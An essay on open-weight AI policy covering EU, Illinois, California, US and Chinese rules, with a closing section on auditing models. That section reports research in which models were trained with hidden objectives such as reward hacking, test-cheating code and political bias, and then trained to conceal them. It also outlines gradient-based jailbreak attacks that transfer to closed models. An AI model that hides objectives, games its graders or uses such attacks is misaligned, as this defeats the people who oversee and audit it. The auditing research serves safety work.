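The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for the exemption. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A licence qualifies if anyone may obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

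Developers may ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids people to pass the model on
- restricts use above a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. OSI allows no restrictions on use. The Commission also does not require training code or a full account of the data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 fail OSI's definition, but their licences pass the EU test.

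Meta, for example, published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, with conditions that concern notices and credit. If Glimmer is below the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU requires only a copyright policy and a training summary from Meta for it. If Meta had released a model above the threshold under the same licence, it would have to meet every obligation in the last column of the table.

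Kimi K3's licence alone disqualifies it from the open-source exemption, because the guidelines rule out separate commercial agreements like the one Moonshot requires of most hosting companies. This applies even though most people who download K3 will never need an agreement. Moonshot would therefore have to write the documentation and appoint an EU representative even if K3 were a small model.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case. Z.ai could call its security review a safety restriction, but the review applies only to the largest hosts and covers every commercial use of the model, so it looks more like a condition on a class of competitor than a limit on a dangerous use. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released under the MIT licence, passes easily.

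### Duties that depend on control

The legislators wrote one set of systemic-risk duties for both kinds of release. Some of them work equally well for both. Moonshot can test a model and assess its risks before publication just as Anthropic can. The duties that continue after release are different:

- A closed provider can search its own records for signs of a serious incident. A publisher of weights has records only from its own service and may learn of an attack from the news, if at all.
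- A closed provider can correct a fault for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A publisher of weights cannot.
- Protecting weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them.

The Commission's powers have the same limit. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that such an order would be fully effective against a closed model, but an order against an open-weight developer would not reach private copies.

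The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the gaps. Signing is voluntary but gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

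The code suggests ways to monitor a model without access to users' conversations. Providers can set up reporting channels, run bug bounties, and watch code repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Like OpenAI's monitoring of forums after GPT-2, these methods would probably miss the most sophisticated attackers. Providers must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days of becoming aware of it, depending on the harm.

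Signatories can stop protecting a model's weights from theft once they have published them. They also need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, an exemption based on marginal risk.

The code asks more of open-weight developers before release. Safeguards should withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the developer plans to distribute the model. The code lists staged access as one measure, including holding back the weights at first. It also asks for outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The provider then sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, but the provider does not have to wait for approval.

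This puts the emphasis before publication, where it is most useful for open models, because afterward a developer can do little more than monitor them. A signatory that published a systemic-risk model without testing how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a published model becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the limit is 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ operations for any other model.

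The new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the extra training data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the new provider takes on the full set of duties.

Very few people will reach that threshold. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 300 million tokens to restore dangerous knowledge, which is about 1/53,000 of the training data for a model trained on 16 trillion tokens. Someone who removes the refusals from K3.1 Pro and posts the result would fall far short of becoming a provider, though this is one of the modifications that most worry safety researchers.

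The high threshold protects hospitals and start-ups that adapt a model for ordinary purposes, and a low threshold would deter many of them. But the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Other rules cover some of the worst uses. The EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security had reported it would. A seller of such a system cannot escape the ban by blaming the original developer.

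A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then have to provide documentation about a model it did not train.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cutoff, or Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were released a year after it.

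On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Arab48 says these companies' replies were about safety, so reports differ on how many companies had to answer each set of questions.

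In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies, so it is not known whether Moonshot or Z.ai is among them. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. But a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

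The requests about training data matter to open-weight developers because publishing under an open-source licence does not exempt them. A company that has released every weight under Apache 2.0 can still have to provide the summary of its training data.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safety measures. It may struggle to collect the fine from a Chinese company with no office or customers in Europe, but evidence about an open-weight model is easier to get. Etailment reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It needs those companies' cooperation to examine their closed models, but it could download GLM-5.3 and start testing at once.

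### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois has taken another approach and turned to private auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none in May 2026. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

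California's two new laws regulate auditors without making developers hire one:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody, unless another law requires it |
| Who audits | A competent third party that the developer chooses and pays | An organisation that a state agency has recognised | From 2029, only auditors on a state register |
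| What access the auditor gets | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to; the auditor must report serious gaps |
| What follows from a bad result | Publication, and possibly a fine | Nothing automatic | The auditor proposes remedies to the developer |
| Open-weight developers | Covered on the same terms | May volunteer on the same terms | Treated like any other client |

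SB 315 defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

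The auditor checks whether the developer has done this. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must hand over unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The law does not mention access to the weights. An auditor could argue that it needs to test the model to check a claim in the framework, and the developer could dispute that.

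Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A bad report does not bar the developer from releasing a model or require it to withdraw one. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

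Because the audit is yearly, it can also come long after a release. The law requires a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments earlier, either before it releases a new model or at the same time. But an open-weight developer could publish the summary and the weights together, leaving outsiders no time to object.

### Open weights under the Illinois act

SB 315 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. The definition excludes access given mainly for research or evaluation, so a gated download for researchers, like Meta's first LLaMA release, would not count as deployment.

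The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any frontier developer in the world whose models people in the state can use. The laws' thresholds exclude more developers than geography does. A model of K3.1 Pro's size would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Moonshot could be subject to all of the EU's systemic-risk duties without having any duties under the Illinois law. Meta and Amazon earn far more than $500 million, so whether they need an audit depends on how much computing they have used for any one model, open or closed.

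The act also limits arguments from marginal risk. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or website. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was hardly more capable than Qwen3 or Kimi K2 would therefore not help it under the act. Because developers cannot use each other's releases as the baseline, the rule partly prevents small increases in risk from adding up.

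SB 315 is less clear about people who modify models. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes a model above the threshold must count all the computing used to make that model and so becomes a frontier developer, which is the opposite of the EU's rule. It would then have to publish a basic report on its version. The company would risk little if it didn't, because the fines for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers.

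From 2027, large developers must register with a state agency before offering a frontier model in Illinois. The duty to register is the developer's, but the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates such a model without a current registration. If a foreign developer never registered, the agency might try to fine an American company that hosted its weights.

### California's rules for auditors

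SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set, by 2028, criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor approved on 9 September. These organisations can be companies, universities or non-profits, and may charge market rates to the developers they assess. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

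A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it. If a person claims that a company caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system, the court can take into account that the company had an audit, though this does not settle the case. This could help a publisher of weights more than a closed developer, because the publisher cannot show that it monitored the person who misused its model, but could show that an independent body examined its precautions before release.

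AB 1405 regulates auditors more strictly. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past year. They must also avoid any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than Illinois's ban on financial interests, and would raise harder questions about an evaluator like Faculty, whose owner runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

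An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators weakened the rule, and the final law bars this only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has a reason to be lenient.

The client receives the report, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish anything. The report must describe any important evidence or systems that the auditor could not examine. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. Someone who decides on their own to download GLM-5.3, test it and publish the results would probably not need to register, because they are examining the model itself and not the controls its developer needs to comply with state law.

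## American and Chinese plans to restrict open weights

The EU and US states let developers decide whether to publish weights. In 2026, American and Chinese officials considered limiting that choice. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government can stop their publication, while the US government can mainly restrict what Americans do with the weights once they are published.

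### The advice to wait in 2024

In an executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in July 2024 that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of any model then available (NTIA, 2024). The agency valued open weights because small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals could build on them.

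NTIA thought the evidence was insufficient to support restricting open weights, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), but it did not conclude that they were safe. The agency wrote that models' marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what the models could do. It advised the government to develop better evidence and to prepare responses to different risk scenarios.

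### Why Washington reconsidered

Two years later, government testers had much of the missing evidence for hacking, though not for biology. UK AISI and CAISI had tested open-weight models in simulated attacks, and each new model got further than the last. Criminals were using such models too. According to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

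Chinese models had also become popular with American developers. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that these models accounted for close to 60% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January. Most of these models were open-weight. Some officials feared that if hospitals, banks and armies built their software on Chinese models, Beijing could influence technical standards, safety rules and even the political assumptions in that software.

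Officials agreed that this was a threat but disagreed about how to respond. The White House had argued in a 2025 plan that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the United States to compete by publishing strong open models of its own.

By late July, officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) also expected the administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.

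### The July letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter against a crackdown. Microsoft organised the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

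The signatories begin with the familiar economic case that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier.

They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside experts can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They also warn that a few closed models would create single points of failure, since intruders can breach a closed developer too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, considered the fear of government limits reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5 in June.

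The signatories ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, instead of restrictions. They also defend distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another. They want legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, but no broad limits on distillation.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good (Anthropic, 2026).

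Amodei has two main fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He considers open weights potentially riskier than closed models for this second group of dangers. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

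He proposes three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling
- deterring distillation on an industrial scale, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its call for targeted action on distillation. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

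Evidence from hacking does not settle this dispute, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, while CrowdStrike described hackers who used a DeepSeek model to attack. In biology, OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss found less danger than Amodei fears, but that model was much weaker than today's. His case for testing first is therefore stronger than either side's general claim about who benefits.

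Amodei's proposal still lacks an essential part, the test result that would block a release. For open models, the tests would also have to include hostile fine-tuning. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

### Who would gain from restrictions

Many signatories make money when open models spread. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers that run the models, Nvidia sells the chips, and start-ups build products on the models without paying for their training. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about Chinese open models, while Huang had praised them as "excellent". Fortune (2026) places him closer to Beijing's position than to that of the two companies.

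Closed developers, on the other hand, would face less low-priced competition if Washington banned Chinese models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, though both keep their strongest models closed. Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, and he opposes a ban, which would provide it most directly. But Anthropic would also benefit from chip controls and action against distillation, which would slow its Chinese competitors, whereas chip controls cost Nvidia sales.

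Two research institutes argue for competition rather than bans. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices, and warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. American developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it only if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

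This would make audited release a condition for a legal benefit. It would also help businesses, which cannot plan around American open models when each release is a one-off. The difficulty is finding models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish. The institute concedes that this range may be narrow, and it would shrink if Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models.

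### What governments can control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint in June, but private copies of an open-weight model have no common server. A government has to either act earlier, on the developer or its chips, or target the companies that serve the model to others.

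| Instrument | Where it takes hold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | The developer, before publication | Existing copies, and developers in other countries |
| Chip controls | The training of future models | Models that already exist, and chips that developers smuggle or rent abroad |
| Entity List | American supplies to a named developer | Americans who download its models |
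| Sanctions on transactions | Contracts and payments between a developer and its customers | Free downloads, if courts treat them as information |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and perhaps their contractors | Everyone else |
| Duties on hosting companies | Customers who use the model as a service | Private machines and hosts abroad |

An American export licence requirement could stop Meta or Amazon from publishing a model, but it would not stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. By itself, it could leave Chinese models with less competition.

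The Entity List could make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy chips for its next model, but it would not remove copies of the current model that people have already downloaded. Sanctions on transactions would have more effect when a licence requires a contract, as Kimi K3's does for most hosting companies.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Even defining which models are banned would be difficult. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, but its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A ban on DeepSeek's models alone would miss such a product, and the next developer might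 hide the origin better. Extending the ban to every model derived from DeepSeek's would cover Rakuten's, even if Rakuten had modified it to make it safer.

A government could enforce such a ban against large companies, which keep records and employ lawyers, but hardly against individuals. It would therefore fail as a defence against criminals, as Amodei argues. It might work better against dependence on foreign suppliers, because the businesses and agencies that would obey it are those whose dependence worries officials. For government systems alone, a procurement ban could achieve much of this with less burden on everyone else.

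Several governments have already restricted Chinese AI services. According to the Atlantic Council, Italy stopped DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia and several American agencies barred its app from official devices. Germany's federal data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app because it sent users' data to China. None of these measures affects downloaded copies of the model, which send no data to China.

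Duties on hosting companies would work best for very large models, which few people can run privately. A law could require hosts to verify customers who want to do security work, watch for attacks and report serious incidents. Such duties might have exposed the hackers CrowdStrike described, but only if they used a commercial host rather than running the model themselves. Small models are easier to run without a host, and so outside these duties, and even the least capable ones today may be as capable as the dangerous models of a few years ago.

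### Beijing's two aims

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. Homeland Security News Wire interprets this as support without conditions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that openness was the first of four views on AI that Xi offered, and that the second was to "ensure security and controllability". China's rules on generative AI also require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster's reading fits what the government did before and after the speech.

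Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were talking to Chinese AI companies about export restrictions and licences for advanced models. The rules could cover both open and closed models, make leaking AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, and restrict the funding of start-ups, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a research institute in Washington, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring public release.

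Beijing has practical reasons to want open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. China also benefits from a gap in American law, which has no tools for regulating weights once they are public. Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving in August towards a three-tier system, in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

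The top tier differs from the red zone that Z.ai and Concordia AI proposed. A model in the red zone is too dangerous to release to anyone, whereas Beijing would let people in China, but not foreigners, use a top-tier model. Such a rule protects a national advantage as well as public safety.

According to Homeland Security News Wire, China's standards body also began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, and the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Such standards could make testing before release routine, but their effect will depend on whether companies have to follow them.

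### The October export proposal

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The ministry said it wanted to stop criminals and hostile groups from using AI against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

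Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describe the main categories:

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that writes malicious code and evades defences above set thresholds; models trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely harm the state, the economy or the public; powerful agents for defence or critical infrastructure |
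| Export licence | Weights, source code and designs of frontier models; models trained on less sensitive "important data"; tools that find and exploit software flaws; advanced agents and AI chip designs |
| No control | Technology that is already public; use of a model through an API, website or app |

A model counts as frontier if it meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
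- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the first figure to a 2023 American executive order. The Biden administration used it again in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, and the United States rescinded that rule in May 2025. The American rule exempted published weights, while the Chinese proposal would cover weights that a company has not yet published.

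No Chinese model released by 20 October had taken 10²⁶ operations to train, according to ChinaTalk, and the largest took about a fifth of that. The size limit covers more Chinese models than the computing limit because Chinese developers often build models that use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, is far over the size limit but probably well under the computing limit. It would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 160 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion if it used all its weights for every token.

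Developers could avoid the size test by keeping a model just below 2 trillion weights. The ranking test is harder to plan for, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and rankings differ. A company might not learn that its model needs a licence until someone publishes a new ranking. Counting usage could also mean that a cheap, popular model needs a licence even if it is neither very capable nor very dangerous.

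### What an automatic licence would do

The ministry promises automatic licences for companies that open-source their models. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". If the ministry keeps that promise, most companies could still publish their models after filing a form. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) adds that the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain, which includes earlier open releases.

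Colville asks whether the system will be little more than paperwork or will give Beijing a new way to control open models. Even if licences were automatic, the ministry would learn of a release before it happened, while it could still prevent the release. If the ministry later made approval discretionary for one class of models, it would already have the forms and the legal basis. Companies cannot get a licence for technologies on the banned list, because exporting them is prohibited.

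The only rule that took effect immediately requires companies to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can specify other cases. The ministry's registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. According to Akin, it is not yet settled which activities companies have to register. The consultation on the other rules closed on 15 November, and Global Times still described them as proposals after that date.

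Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, during the consultation, although the model was above the draft's proposed size limit. ChinaTalk had pointed out that the exemption for public technology gave companies a reason to publish before the rules became final.

Other companies became more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot had done with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These decisions followed the proposal, but it may not have caused them. Alibaba earns more from a model that no other company can offer, and Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 for safety reasons two months before the draft.

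### Countries that build on open models

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, it would affect governments that have built national AI projects on their models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and the developers of 40 have disclosed how they made them. They built 19 from existing open-weight models, 17 from scratch and 4 using both methods. More than half of the 40 therefore rely at least partly on someone else's weights, though not always on Chinese ones.

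Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is built on Qwen, as is a model that the Japanese laboratory Abeja made with government money, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Japan's government also helped to fund Rakuten AI 3.0. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) predicts uncertainty for businesses in India that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models, because they cannot know which future versions they will be able to download.

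A writer in Lawfare compares China's open models with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia came to depend on one supplier and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is only partly right, because a supplier of network equipment can withhold parts and maintenance, whereas Alibaba cannot disable a copy of its Qwen model in Singapore, and another company can host it. Countries that use Qwen depend on Alibaba for new versions instead. A country that kept an old model would fall further behind each month and would have to repair newly discovered faults itself.

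Such a country could move to an American open-weight model, train its own, or pay for a closed one. It could also easily use Chinese models through an API, which the Chinese draft would leave uncontrolled. A ministry that now runs a Chinese model on its own computers could switch to the same company's service in China. It would then send its data abroad and could lose access at any time, risks it avoids by running the model itself.

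CNAS sees the October draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published *Beyond the Binary*, had warned Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace its dependence on American companies with another. A government can reduce that risk by keeping copies of the weights, testing its software with models from several countries and training staff who can adapt them. These steps don't replace the ability to train a leading model, but they would give the government time to find another supplier if a country stopped publishing weights.

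## Audits with and without access to the weights

A government that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can also examine it. Supporters of open weights count this among the main benefits. Tse and colleagues argue that outside researchers, regulators and civil society groups can check a published model for bugs, biases and behavior that doesn't match its developer's claims. Researchers have tested part of this argument by planting faults in models and seeing whether auditors can find them.

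### Five levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that auditors cannot examine a model thoroughly if they can only question it. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had hardly gone further than that, as far as the public knew. They distinguish five levels of access:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
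|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Run standard tests, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use those probabilities to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Compute attacks from the model's internals, study its internal activity, fine-tune it |
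| White-box | The weights | All of the above, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot rule one out, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the host's filters. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanations of its answers are unreliable, since they often do not match how it produced those answers.

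With the weights, an auditor can search for faults more efficiently. Training uses a derivative to find out which change to the weights would reduce the model's error. An attack can use the same method on the input:

x ← x + ε · ∂H/∂x

Here x is the input in numerical form, H measures how strongly the model favours a harmful answer, and ε is a small step size. This works well for images, whose pixels can change slightly. Words can only be replaced whole, so attacks on language models use the derivative to choose which words to swap. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Published weights can therefore help people test models whose weights are private.

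Casper and colleagues also give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but may miss the question that would reveal a difference. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than harmless answers, though the classifier may fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

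*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more credit to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that such access carries fewer risks than stronger access and shows how the system would behave in practice. Seeing that behavior is important for auditing a closed service, because its filters are part of what customers use and an auditor who studied only the weights would miss them. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some audits need more than black-box access.

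An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but usually little outside-the-box access. DeepSeek, for example, says it did not intentionally train on synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the last phase of its main training, although web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found it unclear which data DeepSeek had collected itself and which came from existing datasets. Outsiders cannot settle either point by inspecting the weights.

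### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a particular objective and tested whether auditors could find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the program that grades a model during training to get high marks. They also trained the model not to reveal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

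One team had neither the weights nor the training data. Comparing it with the other teams cannot show how much the weights helped, because any advantage those teams had could have come from the data.

The training data could have been very helpful in this case, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on invented documents that described the behaviour, and an auditor with the data could find and read them. The weights offer less direct evidence. They let an auditor study the model's internal activity, and also control the exact text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Marks and colleagues used this control to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and to remove the chat format so that the model continued a piece of text. Both methods can bring out information that a model has learned to withhold when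 it replies as an assistant.

Someone who audits GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V3 has the weights but not the training data, and this experiment did not test that situation. The experiment also included no innocent models, which made the task easier in one way than a real audit, because a team could not wrongly accuse one.

### Questioning a model or reading its internals

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to compare auditing tools. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats other people's work normally, and a third writes software that cheats on its tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models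 not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

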